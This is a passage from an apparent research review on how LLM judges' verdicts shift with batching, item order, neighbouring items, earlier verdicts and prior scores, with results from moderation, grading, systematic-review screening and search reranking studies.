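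For the last row of the table, the agent program sent Haiku the items in batches of fifty and did not let the researchers set the temperature. Repeat agreement on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, even though the repeated prompts were identical. The experiment does not separate the effects of the batches, the program and the temperature. Still, a developer who sends items in batches should measure the noise by repeating whole batches, because it may differ from the noise on single items.

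The letters that stand for the answers can also affect the verdict. When Zhu and Zhang swapped which of A and B meant "correct" in an early part of their audit, the ranking of the solutions tended to reverse, with a median correlation of −0.63. Near-ties probably exaggerate this result too.

### Repeatable verdicts that still depend on the window

High repeat reliability doesn't show that a model judges well, since a program that always picked the first of two answers would repeat itself perfectly. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a milder case in Qwen 3 8B. They tested 21 models at temperature 0 and repeated the comparisons three to five times for 16 of them. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeat reliability, 0.992 out of 1. But when they showed every pair of answers in both orders, it favored one position about 69% of the time, the strongest such bias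 of any model they tested. On questions with objectively correct answers, its agreement with the labels was only 0.289 after correction for chance.

Repeating a request keeps the answers in the same order, so it cannot show whether an answer's position affects the verdict. Norman and colleagues found this effect by swapping the answers, which changed 9% of verdicts for the median model on a standard set of chatbot conversations and 17% on the harder set with objectively correct answers.

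*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that agreement between repeated runs of one prompt measures only the noise in producing the output, so testing the effect of wording requires different wordings. Likewise, testing the effect of neighbours requires changing the neighbours. Qwen3-4B graded the student's answer about optimum conditions PARTIAL in one batch and CORRECT in another, with near-certainty both times. If a teacher reran each batch a hundred times, the grade would almost never change within a batch, but it would still differ between the two batches nearly every time.

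## Controlled experiments that change only the surrounding items

Xie and Alanwar tested how much surrounding items affect a verdict by having language models judge the same items several times alongside different ones. They used 2,000 items for each of three tasks. In the harm task, the models rated social-media comments from 0 to 4, and a rating of 2 (insults or harassment aimed at a person) or higher flagged the comment. In the grading task, they marked school science answers as incorrect, partial or correct, and only correct answers passed. In the star task, they read Yelp reviews and predicted the customer's rating, with a cut-off at four stars.

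Xie and Alanwar first had each model judge every item alone. They then shuffled the 2,000 items, split them into 80 batches of 25 and put each batch into one prompt. They did this three times, so each model gave every item one verdict alone and three in random batches. The models ran at temperature 0. For the science answers and the reviews, Xie and Alanwar also told the model in the prompt that each item is judged on its own.

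As baselines, Xie and Alanwar renamed the item labels (from c0, c1 and so on to m0, m1 and so on), reworded the instruction, and ran the same prompts one at a time instead of in batches, which changes only the rounding in the model's arithmetic.

### How many decisions change

The table gives the share of decisions that differ between two random sets of batches, with the largest of the three baselines in brackets.

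| Model | Harm | Grading | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% (4.6%) | 12.9% (4.7%) | 3.9% (2.2%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5% (6.2%) | 11.7% (4.6%) | 3.6% (1.7%) |
| Gemma-4 | 13.0% (4.4%) | 10.7% (4.2%) | 2.9% (1.4%) |
| Granite | 15.7% (5.9%) | 21.7% (8.4%) | 3.5% (2.1%) |
| GLM-4 | 16.2% (6.5%) | 15.6% (8.0%) | 2.9% (1.3%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.0% (3.8%) | 9.1% (2.8%) | not run |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.6% (5.5%) | 10.3% (4.7%) | not run |
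| Gemma-4-31B | 8.4% (2.6%) | 5.9% (1.8%) | not run |
| GLM-4-32B | 11.1% (3.2%) | 10.6% (4.3%) | not run |

On harm and grading, new batches changed 11–22% of decisions for the five small models (4–9 billion parameters) and 6–15% for the four larger ones (14–32 billion). These rates are about two to three and a half times the largest baseline. Rounding alone changed 0.5–2.1% of the small models' decisions. *ChainCheck* (2026), an unrelated study, found a similar rate for Gemma-4-31B when only the layout of the scoring batches changed. This changed the outcome of 17 of 2,214 comparisons between two scores (0.77%), and in all 17 the scores were less than 0.001 apart.

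The results for star ratings were different. A new batch changed the written rating of 16–21% of the reviews, but only 2.9–3.9% of the decisions, because most changes were between neighbouring ratings on the same side of the cut-off, such as from four stars to five. Before the runs, Xie and Alanwar had decided to call the effect general only if new batches flipped at least two percentage points more decisions than the largest baseline, even at the low end of the margin of error. All five small models met this threshold on grading, but none did on star ratings. Xie and Alanwar therefore claim a general effect only for judgments with real ambiguity. This seems right, since the models agreed with the true star ratings far better than with the human labels on the other two tasks.

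A check against human labels would have missed most of these flips. For the small models on harm and grading, AUROC, which measures ranking quality, differed by −0.033 to +0.010 between single-item grading and batches. As with Gemma-4, Granite's AUROC on harm rose slightly, from 0.824 to 0.834, while the share of comments it flagged fell from 59% to 43%.

Rating comments in batches raised the larger models' AUROC on harm by as much as 0.057. Much of that gain comes from having fewer ties, which AUROC counts as half. These models gave level 3 to 36–52% of comments rated alone but only 21–39% of those rated in batches. Xie and Alanwar also computed AUROC from the average level weighted by the model's probabilities, which almost never produces ties. On harm and grading, this AUROC changed by no more than 0.023 in either direction, so batching spread the ratings out without ordering the comments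 noticeably better.

The changes can also affect some groups of people more than others. In an earlier run with 2,000 comments, Gemma-4 flagged 58% of the comments that target a race when it judged them alone and 35% when it judged them in batches. GLM-4 flagged more of the same comments in batches (55%) than alone (49%). These are point estimates, so small differences between groups mean little, but saving tokens would be hard to justify if it meant enforcing a rule against racist abuse 23 points less often.

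### Order, slot and membership

Xie and Alanwar separated the effects of order, slot and membership by subtracting flip rates, as described earlier. The table gives the lowest and highest estimates for the five small models on harm and grading, first as shares of the variance in the hidden scores, and then as shares of the flips.

| Source | Share of hidden variance | Share of flips |
|---|---|---|
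| Order of the neighbours | 42–69% | 62–80% |
| The item's slot | 9–32% | 5–17% |
| Membership | 1–25% | 0–14% |
| Slot and membership combined | −7% to 18% | −2% to 16% |

Order is the largest source of disagreement on both scales. Shuffling the same 25 comments produces most of the disagreement that replacing them with 25 new ones would. The negative estimates are sampling error, since a source's true contribution can't be below zero.

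It is less clear whether the verdict depends on which other items are present. Xie and Alanwar set a criterion in advance. When an item kept its slot, replacing its neighbours had to cause clearly more disagreement than reshuffling them, on at least two tasks for at least three of the five models. The results met this criterion, with every model showing the effect on both tasks.

But the comparison gave too much weight to the first slot, where decisions flip less often, so it understated the effect of reordering and overstated the effect of membership. With the weight corrected, only one model passed on both tasks. Xie and Alanwar then added other items that happened to keep their slots, which made the estimate more precise, and three models passed again. They call the result borderline. Because the outcome depends on whether those items are included, the test is weak evidence by itself.

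A later run, in which the small models judged every batch in nine different orders, gave better evidence. Batch membership accounted for 11–22% of the hidden variance and was clearly above zero for all five models on both tasks, so it has a real effect, though a smaller one than order. Frohmann and colleagues also note that a document's score varies with the other documents in its prompt even if their order is fixed.

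### Confidence, batch size and model size

Xie and Alanwar found that verdicts flip even on items a model is sure about. They counted a model as unsure about an item if, judging it alone, the model gave it a probability between 0.1 and 0.9 of reaching the cut-off. On harm and grading, unsure items flipped between batches 14–38% of the time, and the other items flipped 6–21% of the time. A system that judges only the unsure items again, one at a time, would therefore miss the flips among the other items. The share of unsure items ranged from 2.4% to 47.8%, depending on the model and task, and when a model is rarely unsure, almost all the flips would be missed.

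Most of the disagreement with single-item grading remained when the batch size was cut from 50 items to five. The share of decisions that differed was 12–23% with 50 items in a prompt, 11–20% with 25, and 9–16% with five.

The effect of model size is easiest to follow in the Qwen3 family, which Xie and Alanwar tested on harm with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters:

| Model | Changed by renaming the label of a single item | Changed by batching |
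|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 24.2% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.2% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.1% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.1% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 17.0% |

The last two rows come from a different sample of comments, so they aren't strictly comparable with the first three. Still, the smallest model is generally unstable, since a new label changes its verdicts as much as 24 neighbours do. The larger models' verdicts barely change with a new label but still change with neighbours. In the other two families with a large model, Gemma-4 and GLM-4, the large version flipped less than the small one. This is only weak evidence of a trend, because there is one large model per family and the runs used different hardware.

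### Proprietary models

All nine models in the main experiment are open-weight, and none is close to the frontier. Xie and Alanwar also used only one prompt template, in English, with all the verdicts in one structured list. The template probably isn't what causes decisions to change, because new batches still changed 6–21% of them across the nine models with a reworded instruction. Another format, such as asking one question at a time in a conversation, could give different results.

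Xie and Alanwar first noticed the problem in a closed model, Jev 1.13, which moderated Chinese video comments in requests of 16. On two public test sets, judging the comments in batches instead of alone changed 9.2% and 10.7% of decisions, while rerunning the same batches changed only 1.7% and 1.5%. Batching the comments by topic instead of in file order changed 6.7% and 8.7%, slightly more than rewording the scoring rules did. Jev returns a separate probability for each comment and writes no list of verdicts, so the neighbours' texts were enough to change its decisions, and its earlier verdicts cannot have been the cause. The model also doesn't seem to have confused one comment with another, because the effect remained after a check that it could copy the right comment word for word.

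*Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (Pipal, Vogel and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of well-known proprietary models. It measured how accurately eight models labeled 3,962 tweets about content moderation, in batches of up to 1,000. Six of the eight lost less than two points of accuracy when going from single tweets to batches of 100. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most 1.1 points, even in batches of 1,000. Two small OpenAI models lost 27 to 36 points in the largest batches, partly because their output was no longer in the required format. Pipal and colleagues conclude that batches of 25 to 100 are safe for most current models.

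Equal accuracy may be enough for a study that needs only totals, but it is weak evidence about how individual tweets are labelled. Pipal and colleagues also shuffled the tweets once and kept that order throughout, so no tweet was judged in two different random batches of the same size. When the models sorted tweets by topic, several became more accurate in larger batches. Pipal and colleagues suggest that the other tweets help a model find the boundaries between categories. If so, a tweet's label depends partly on the tweets around it.

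*SEFORA* (2026), a study of feedback on student essays, makes the same inference more explicitly. It used a small Gemini model to score how similar two pieces of feedback are. The model's scores agreed with human scores about as well when it rated pairs in batches of 50 as when it rated them one at a time. The paper concludes that batching does not meaningfully alter the model's judgments, but supporting that conclusion would require comparing the batched and single-pair scores directly.

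### Editing an answer halfway through

In a normal batch, the neighbours' texts and the model's earlier verdicts change together. To separate their effects, Xie and Alanwar interrupted the model while it was writing. They chose 200 target items for each task and proceeded as follows:

1. The model judges a batch with the target in the middle or at the end.
2. They cut its answer off just before the digit for the target. The context window now holds the instructions, all 25 texts and the verdicts so far.
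3. They replace either the earlier verdicts, or the neighbours' texts, or both, with those from a second batch in which the same target had 24 other neighbours.
4. They read off the probabilities for the next digit and check whether the decision has changed.

When they changed nothing in step 3, the model wrote the same verdict as before in 97.8–99.5% of cases, so the interruption itself does little harm. The edits had much larger effects on harm and grading:

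| Edit | Target decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Earlier verdicts from the other batch | 7–23% |
| Neighbours' texts from the other batch | 9–26% |
| Both from the other batch | 9–22% |
| Own earlier verdicts in shuffled order | 5–19% |
| Earlier verdicts lowered by one level | 8–54% |
| Earlier verdicts replaced by single-item verdicts | 2–12% |
| Neighbours' texts replaced by dashes | 12–41% |

Both routes therefore have effects of similar strength. The verdicts' values matter, not just their presence, since lowering each verdict by one level changed up to 54% of the decisions. Replacing them with the verdicts the model gives the same neighbours when it judges them alone had the smallest effect, perhaps because those verdicts fit the texts.

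Swapping both the texts and the verdicts of the surrounding items changed fewer decisions than the two separate swaps added together for every model and task, and fewer than either swap alone in seven of ten cases. For GLM-4 on grading, new verdicts alone changed 21% of the decisions, new texts alone changed 26%, and both together changed only 14%.

Overlap explains part of this, since a target that either swap would flip counts only once if both are made, but it cannot explain why both swaps together have less effect than one alone. After a double swap, the batch is different but its verdicts still match its texts, whereas a single swap leaves verdicts that belong to other texts. If the model uses its earlier verdicts to work out how strict to be, a 3 next to a death threat suggests a different standard from a 3 next to a mild joke, and a mismatched list suggests no standard.

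The probabilities support this. In an invented example, a comment has these probabilities of being flagged, depending on which batch supplies the texts and which the verdicts:

| | Verdicts from batch A | Verdicts from batch B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts from batch A | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Texts from batch B | 0.5 | 0.8 |

With A's verdicts, switching from A's texts to B's lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.5. With B's verdicts, the same switch raises it from 0.5 to 0.8. The effect of the texts therefore depends on the verdicts. If the texts added a fixed amount to the comment's score regardless of the verdicts, the switch could not raise the probability in one case and lower it in the other. Stretching or compressing the scale cannot explain the difference either, because it would alter the size of each change but not its direction.

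Xie and Alanwar found this pattern, with a gap of more than 0.2, in 349 of 3,991 cases. They estimate that rounding errors could account for about 60 of them, or at most 115. In 95% of the 349, the mismatched combinations were closer to 0.5. The model had become less certain, as one would expect if texts and verdicts inform its decisions only in combination. This also limits how far the results apply to ordinary batches, in which texts and verdicts always match. The experiment proves that each route can change a decision, but it does not show how many of the flips each route causes.

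### A history of yes and no

Temkit (2026), in *AMEL* ("accumulated message effects on LLM judgments"), studied the effect of earlier verdicts in a conversation, where the model answers one question at a time and can see its previous answers. In a batch, the earlier verdicts are mixed with everything else in the prompt. The questions were whether a piece of code is ready for production, whether a comment is appropriate and whether a meal is healthy. Each of 63 test items appeared either in a fresh conversation or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with prepared answers. The prepared answers were correct, but Temkit chose the earlier questions so that 90% of the answers were "no", 90% were "yes", or half were each. Twelve models judged each test item ten times in every condition, which took 84,088 requests.

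The most common answer differed from the one in a fresh conversation in 15.3% of the combinations of model, item and history. The rate was 29% for code, 11% for comments and 6% for meals. Chance should explain only a small part of these differences, because the models gave the same answer in about 97% of repetitions in a fresh conversation.

*AMEL* tests stronger models than the batch experiment does, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer releases have since replaced. Temkit measures the shift as Cohen's *d*, the average change divided by its standard deviation. Ignoring the sign, *d* was 0.17 for both GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, 0.22 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.34 for the small GPT-4.1 Nano. These figures depend on how one treats the 7% of answers that Temkit's software could not read as yes or no. If all of these had gone against the effect, the overall *d* would have been 0.03 instead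 of 0.17. This uncertainty is greatest for Opus 4.6, since 22% of its answers were unreadable.

As in the batches, verdicts on doubtful items shifted most, but verdicts on other items shifted too. *d* was 0.36 for items where a model's fresh answers were most evenly split, and 0.15 for items where it had given the same answer in every fresh attempt.

The direction of the shift is less clear than its size. Temkit's score is the change in the probability of the most common answer in the history, or of "no" when the history is balanced. It averaged −0.113 after mostly "no", −0.101 after a balanced history and +0.053 after mostly "yes". By that definition, the −0.113 means that a history of mostly "no" made another "no" less likely. Temkit instead interprets it as a shift towards "no", and concludes that models tend to follow their history. But in a separate test on code review, GPT-4.1 Nano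 and Llama 3.2 3B both became more likely to begin with "Yes" after a history of either mostly "no" or mostly "yes", which supports the first interpretation but doesn't settle the question.

A shift away from recent answers would not be unusual. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) describes a test in which a model rated the same moderately relevant documents after seeing either irrelevant or highly relevant ones. According to Temkit, the model judged the documents more strictly when they followed highly relevant ones.

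Temkit also reports that five earlier answers have as much effect as fifty, and that five lopsided answers have the same effect wherever they appear among 45 balanced ones. The first result holds for the whole panel of models, though no test used fewer than five answers. The second is doubtful because of the code review results. There, the average shift for GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B was −0.36 to −0.39, depending on where the five lopsided answers appeared. But fifty balanced answers alone had shifted the same two models by −0.30 and −0.45 on the same items, an average of about −0.38. The lopsided answers seem to have added nothing, so their position could hardly have mattered.

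The shift in these two models depended mainly on whether the conversation contained any earlier judgments. When Temkit filled it with fifty factual questions instead, such as what the capital of France is, the shift shrank to −0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano and −0.18 for Llama. The length of the conversation is therefore not the main cause, at least for these models on code.

### A score from an earlier round

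Some systems show the judge an earlier score for the item it is about to judge, for example when a person or model revises a text until it passes. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether this pulls the new score towards the old one. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The judge saw the text alone, the text with a note that it was a revision, or the text with that note, an attempt number and a prior score. The prior score was a random number below 4, unrelated to the text, but the prompt presented it as real. Each model judged each text 100 times in each condition at each of four temperatures, which gave 185,271 valid scores.

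| Model | Change in average score | Change in share that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 points |

Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw a low prior score, and only Llama 3.1 8B's change could be due to chance. The two best-known commercial models changed most, so being a strong model did not prevent the effect. But the averages come from only 20 texts and may not hold for others. For Claude, the plausible range for the average change is −0.25 to −1.14, and more repetitions on the same texts would not narrow it.

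The value of the prior score sometimes made little difference. GPT-4.1 gave one story an average of 5.00 with no note, 4.80 when a note called it a revision, and 4.36 when the note gave a prior score. That last average was nearly the same whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. For a summary of relativity, however, the new score rose with the prior one. Kapetanovic and colleagues point out that the note with the prior score also added an attempt number, so they cannot attribute the whole drop to the score.

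The effect also varied by type of text, and the two studies of carried-over judgments had opposite results for code review. It was the most affected task in *AMEL* and the least affected in the study by Kapetanovic and colleagues, where scores dropped by an average of 0.05 points, compared with about 0.3 for the other types. The two studies used different models and different questions. Temkit asked for a yes or no on whether code was ready for production, a standard on which the human annotators in that study agreed poorly, while Kapetanovic and colleagues asked for a score against a written rubric.

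An earlier verdict on the same item can be useful, unlike a grade for someone else's answer, but it can also be wrong. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested how wrong verdicts affect GPT-4.1, using 441 human-labeled items from a company's system for checking message campaigns. The original classifier had been wrong on 222 items. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when it saw no earlier label, but only 11.3% when it saw the wrong one. The classifier had been right on the other 219 items, so the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label instead. GPT-4.1 had got 167 of these right without a label, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of them (10.2%).

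Telling the model to disregard the earlier information helped with the wrong label but not with the prior score. With that warning, GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 219 cases was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was present. For the summary of relativity, the prior score lowered the new one by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63 points.

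### The same habits in people

People also judge an item relative to the items around it. Allen Parducci's range-frequency model of 1965 treats a rating as a compromise between an item's place within the range of the set and its rank among the other items. A rude comment is near the hostile end of the range among friendly remarks and near the mild end among threats, so the same person may rate it differently in the two sets. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires, and found that a decision in one direction made the next one more likely to go the other way, regardless of the merits of the case. The pattern was stronger after longer streaks, among less experienced decision-makers and where accuracy was rewarded less. Chen and colleagues attribute it mainly to the gambler's fallacy, the belief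 that a streak is due to end, although they could not fully rule out that each case looked better or worse in comparison with the one before it. Unlike these people, Temkit's models were not moved further by a longer history. Neither Temkit nor Xie and Alanwar gave their batches or histories to human judges, so it is unknown whether people would flip more or fewer verdicts than the models on the same items.

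## Batches in study screening and document ranking

A systematic review is meant to cover all the research on a question. Reviewers first screen the results of a database search, reading hundreds or thousands of titles and abstracts and excluding the papers that cannot be relevant. Nobody normally looks at an excluded paper again, so wrongly excluding one removes evidence from the review. Reviewers who use a language model for screening can save money by putting many abstracts into one prompt.

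Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, measured how batching changes screening decisions. They had Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini decide whether to include each of 6,642 papers from five finished software engineering reviews, with the papers presented both one at a time and in batches of 20. They also ran both setups with a sentence added to the prompt giving the true share of relevant papers in the review.

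Batching changed 16.0% of Llama's decisions on average, ranging from 5.6% to 26.7% depending on the review. The extra sentence changed only 0.9–2.3% of its decisions on single papers and none of its 6,642 decisions in batches. Hida and colleagues interpret the lack of any changes in batches as a sign of low noise. A count of exactly zero is surprising, though, because rounding alone flips some decisions in other models. The count would also be zero if the sentence had never been included in the batch prompts.

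For GPT-5-mini, batching changed 1.3–14.0% of decisions (5.7% on average), but chance is harder to rule out because the extra sentence alone changed up to 9.3%, and Pipal and colleagues note that OpenAI does not let users set this model's temperature to 0. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, show how much chance can matter in screening. They ran GPT-5.4 twice over the same 1,131 papers, with the same instructions and files of about 100 papers each. The runs found 261 and 262 of the 316 papers known to be eligible, but their decisions differed on 94 papers (8.3%), including 29 eligible ones that only one run kept.

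But chance should move about as many decisions one way as the other. In four of Hida and colleagues' five reviews, significantly more of GPT-5-mini's changes went in one direction, so batching probably has some effect on this model too. Their test treats papers from the same prompt as independent, so it overstates the certainty of the result.

### A higher score with more wrong decisions

In one of the five reviews, only 71 of 2,048 papers were relevant. A model that excluded everything would be 96.5% accurate and useless, so Hida and colleagues score the models with *F2*, which penalises missed papers more heavily:

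F2 = 5*H* / (5*H* + 4*M* + *E*)

Here *H* is the number of relevant papers the model includes, *M* the number it misses and *E* the number of irrelevant papers it includes. A perfect score is 1, and one missed paper lowers the score as much as four irrelevant ones.

Batching raised Llama's F2 on this review from 0.37 to 0.46. It also changed 114 decisions, of which 29 became right and 85 became wrong. Llama moved 101 papers from exclude to include, and 29 of them were relevant. The other 13 changes went from include to exclude, and all 13 of those papers were relevant. Together with the two scores, these counts determine the rest of the result to within a few papers:

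| | Judged alone | Judged in batches |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant papers included | 30 | 46 |
| Relevant papers missed | 41 | 25 |
| Irrelevant papers included | about 95 | about 167 |
| F2 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Accuracy | 93% | 91% |

Batching made the screening less accurate but arguably more useful, because most reviewers would gladly read 72 extra papers to find 16 more relevant ones. The 16 is a net gain, since Llama identified 29 more relevant papers in batches but missed 13 that it had found when it judged them alone. No score computed from the totals can show those 13 misses.

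On the other four reviews, the same change to the prompt raised F2 by 0.043 in one and lowered it by 0.034, 0.092 and 0.101 in the other three. Hida and colleagues conclude that batching can be worthwhile, but that reviewers should first compare it with single-item grading on a sample from their own review.

### Drift towards a middling inclusion rate

The direction of Llama's changes depended on how many papers were relevant. The table shows how much batching changed the share of papers each model included.

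| Relevant papers in the review | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | +7.8 points | −0.7 points |
| 3.5% | +4.3 points | +0.6 points |
| 10.5% | +3.5 points | −0.3 points |
| 17.4% | +10.5 points | +6.0 points |
| 53.0% | −25.3 points | −11.0 points |

In the last review, Llama changed 80 of 300 decisions, 78 of them from include to exclude. This looks more like a stricter standard than random variation. Hida and colleagues suggest that the model may tend to include a moderate share of each batch. In the first review, more than half of random batches of 20 contain no relevant papers, so a model that tends to pick a few from every batch would include too many. In the last review, a typical batch contains ten or eleven relevant papers, so the same tendency would exclude too many.

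They present this as a hypothesis. Only one review had a high share of relevant papers, and GPT-5-mini followed the pattern only in part. Giving the models the true share did not correct the drift in that review, so if the hypothesis is right, a lack of information about that share is not the only cause of the tendency.

### The case for batching

Batching saves a lot of money. Labeling 100,000 tweets on four questions takes 400,000 requests if each covers one question about one tweet, but 4,000 if each contains 25 tweets and all four questions. Pipal and colleagues estimate that this reduces the cost from about $337 to under $50. Most of their models lost less than two points of accuracy in batches of up to 100, and asking up to ten questions at once lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 points for seven of the eight models. *Retrieval-to-abstraction LLM-assisted literature synthesis* describes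 a screening pipeline that also uses batches, with 25 titles per prompt, a size its developers chose after pilot tests.

Some models do better in batches. Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, had four models screen 790 papers for a medical review of stem cell treatment after heart attacks, in batches of 1 to 790. Gemini 2.5 Pro found at least 99% of the 93 relevant papers at every batch size below 790, and 98% when all 790 papers were in one prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 85% when it judged papers alone and 98% in batches of 200. GPT-5-mini did much worse in large batches, finding 88% in batches of 200 but 48% in batches of 400.

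This task involved comparing papers. The 93 relevant papers reported on only 53 trials, and the prompt instructed the models to include any paper from a study they had already included. A model can follow that instruction only if both papers are in its context window, which may be one reason Flash improved.

Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026), in *Navigating the Prompt Space*, make a broader claim for batching. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash sort the titles of US congressional bills into policy topics, using five batch sizes and eight versions of the prompt. In more than half of the combinations, judging one title at a time was not the most accurate choice. This is weak evidence against single-item grading, because if batch size made no difference, judging one title at a time would still fail to be the most accurate of the five sizes in about four out of five combinations.

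### What the averages leave out

Pipal and colleagues argue that batching adds less error than researchers already accept from human coders, who disagreed on 6–21% of the labels. But coder disagreement counts every tweet on which two people differ, while the loss of accuracy from batching is a net figure, in which newly correct labels offset newly wrong ones. Coder disagreement should instead be compared with the flip rate between single and batched labels, which their paper does not give.

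When Flash's detection rate rose from 85% to 98%, its verdicts on about 12 of the 93 relevant papers must have changed, and more may have changed in ways that cancelled out. Fagerberg and colleagues ran every condition ten times, but always with the papers in the same order, so each paper had the same neighbours and position in all ten runs.

Averages can also hide items that get no verdict. Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, put ten items into each prompt for 34 classification tasks from political science. The average F1, which is similar to F2 but weights both kinds of error equally, changed by between −0.025 and +0.010 for the five open-weight models, with unusable answers counted as failures. But Gemma 4 26B returned unusable output for 72% of the items on one task, and Qwen3-30B-A3B did so for 51% on another. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 did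 so for 68%. With one item per prompt, only 0.064% of all outputs were unusable. In Fagerberg and colleagues' study, GPT-5 never returned a valid table for a batch of 400 papers, even after several attempts. If screening software treated a missing verdict as "exclude", it would remove papers that the model had never judged.

None of these studies shows how much of the change comes from the other papers in the batch. A batch prompt is also longer than a single-paper prompt and requires a list or table instead of one answer, and either difference could change a verdict. When Figalová and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 all 1,131 papers in one file, it found 66.8% of the eligible ones, compared with 82.6% when the papers were split into files of about 100. They note that the length of the context, limits on the response and the behaviour of the web interface could all have contributed. No paper in any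 of these studies, including Hida and colleagues', appeared in two different batches of the same size. Separating these causes requires moving the same paper between batches while keeping the form of the prompt the same.

### Noise, order and neighbours in document ranking

Search engine researchers have run such tests. A search engine often finds about 100 documents with a fast keyword match, then has a language model judge which are relevant to the query. Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking*, trained a small Qwen model for this job and tested it on BRIGHT, a benchmark of queries whose relevant documents are hard to recognise. For each query, they picked one relevant document and had the model judge it in 30 batches under each of three conditions. In the first, all 30 batches were identical, so only the model's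 random choice of words could change the verdict. In the second, the same documents came in a new order each time, and in the third, the other documents changed as well.

Huang and colleagues report the variance of the verdicts, which is half the flip rate, so doubling it gives these approximate flip rates:

| What changes between batches | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6% | 12.4% |
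| Order | 15.2% | 20.6% |
| Order and neighbours | 16.6% | 22.6% |

Order accounts for about 16% of the total disagreement in batches of two and 36% in batches of ten. The neighbours' share stays at about 9%, and chance accounts for more than half even in batches of ten. Order also mattered more than which items were in the batch in Xie and Alanwar's experiments. The model recognised the relevant document 26–28% of the time in every condition, so its accuracy does not reveal these differences.

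The other passages in a batch can be a good reason to judge a passage differently. Huang and colleagues give the example of a query about the ecological role of sea otters in kelp forests. One passage explains that sea urchins can devastate kelp if no predator controls them, but does not mention otters. It is clearly relevant when it appears with a passage explaining that otters control the urchins, but looks off topic when it appears with one about whales and seals.

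Because the verdict depends on the batch, Huang and colleagues define a document's *contextual relevance* as the probability that the model judges it relevant, averaged over all the batches it could appear in. They estimate this probability by sampling random batches. With 100 batches of ten, the model judges each of 100 documents about ten times, and the method ranks the documents by their share of positive verdicts. A second version starts with random batches, then fills later ones mainly with documents that look promising.

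Both versions ranked documents better than a standard sorting method that needs about as many requests. On BRIGHT, random batches scored 0.287 and the best adaptive version 0.294, compared with 0.256 for sorting. However, the adaptive version doesn't quite measure what the definition describes, because it increasingly groups promising documents together. Their later verdicts therefore come from a different kind of batch than their early ones.

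### Equal rankings, different decisions

The scores in the last paragraph are values of *nDCG@10*, the usual measure of ranking quality. It gives each of the top ten documents credit for its relevance, divided by log₂(rank + 1), so first place has a weight of 1, second place 0.63 and third place 0.5. The sum is divided by the highest possible sum. If only two documents are relevant and they come first and third, the score is (1 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.63) = 0.92. Documents below tenth place get no credit, and the scores used to rank the documents affect the result only through the order they produce.

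The scores themselves matter when a system keeps every document above a cut-off. Frohmann and colleagues had each model grade 100 candidates per query from 0 to 3, in five prompts of 20, and repeated this with the candidates in new orders. They measured the overlap between two kept sets by dividing the number of documents in both by the number in at least one. If two sets each contain 20 documents and have 16 in common, the overlap is 16/24, or 0.67. The table shows averages over 18 document collections, with ten random orders per query.

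| Scorer | nDCG@10 | Overlap of kept sets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 0.370 | 0.439 |
| Trained on scores from one order | 0.449 | 0.656 |
| Trained on scores averaged over ten orders | 0.455 | 0.743 |
| Order-consistency training | 0.459 | 0.835 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.468 | 0.707 |

Two other training methods that use shuffled lists had an nDCG@10 of about 0.455 and an overlap of 0.76. They and the three trained scorers in the table are the five nearly tied scorers mentioned earlier, whose nDCG@10 differs by at most 0.010. GPT-5.4 ranks best, but the set it keeps is less stable than those of all four scorers trained with shuffled lists. Some of this instability may be noise between identical requests, which Frohmann and colleagues did not measure for GPT-5.4's kept sets. Noise explains little of the instability in their own scorer, which had an overlap of 0.985 when the order stayed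 the same.

The 100 candidates in this test fill five prompts, so shuffling them changes both each document's position and which documents share its prompt. For the untrained model, a document's position and its prompt explained less than a fifth of the variation in its score. The remaining variation is consistent with influence from the other documents in the prompt, though Frohmann and colleagues could not rule out other interactions.

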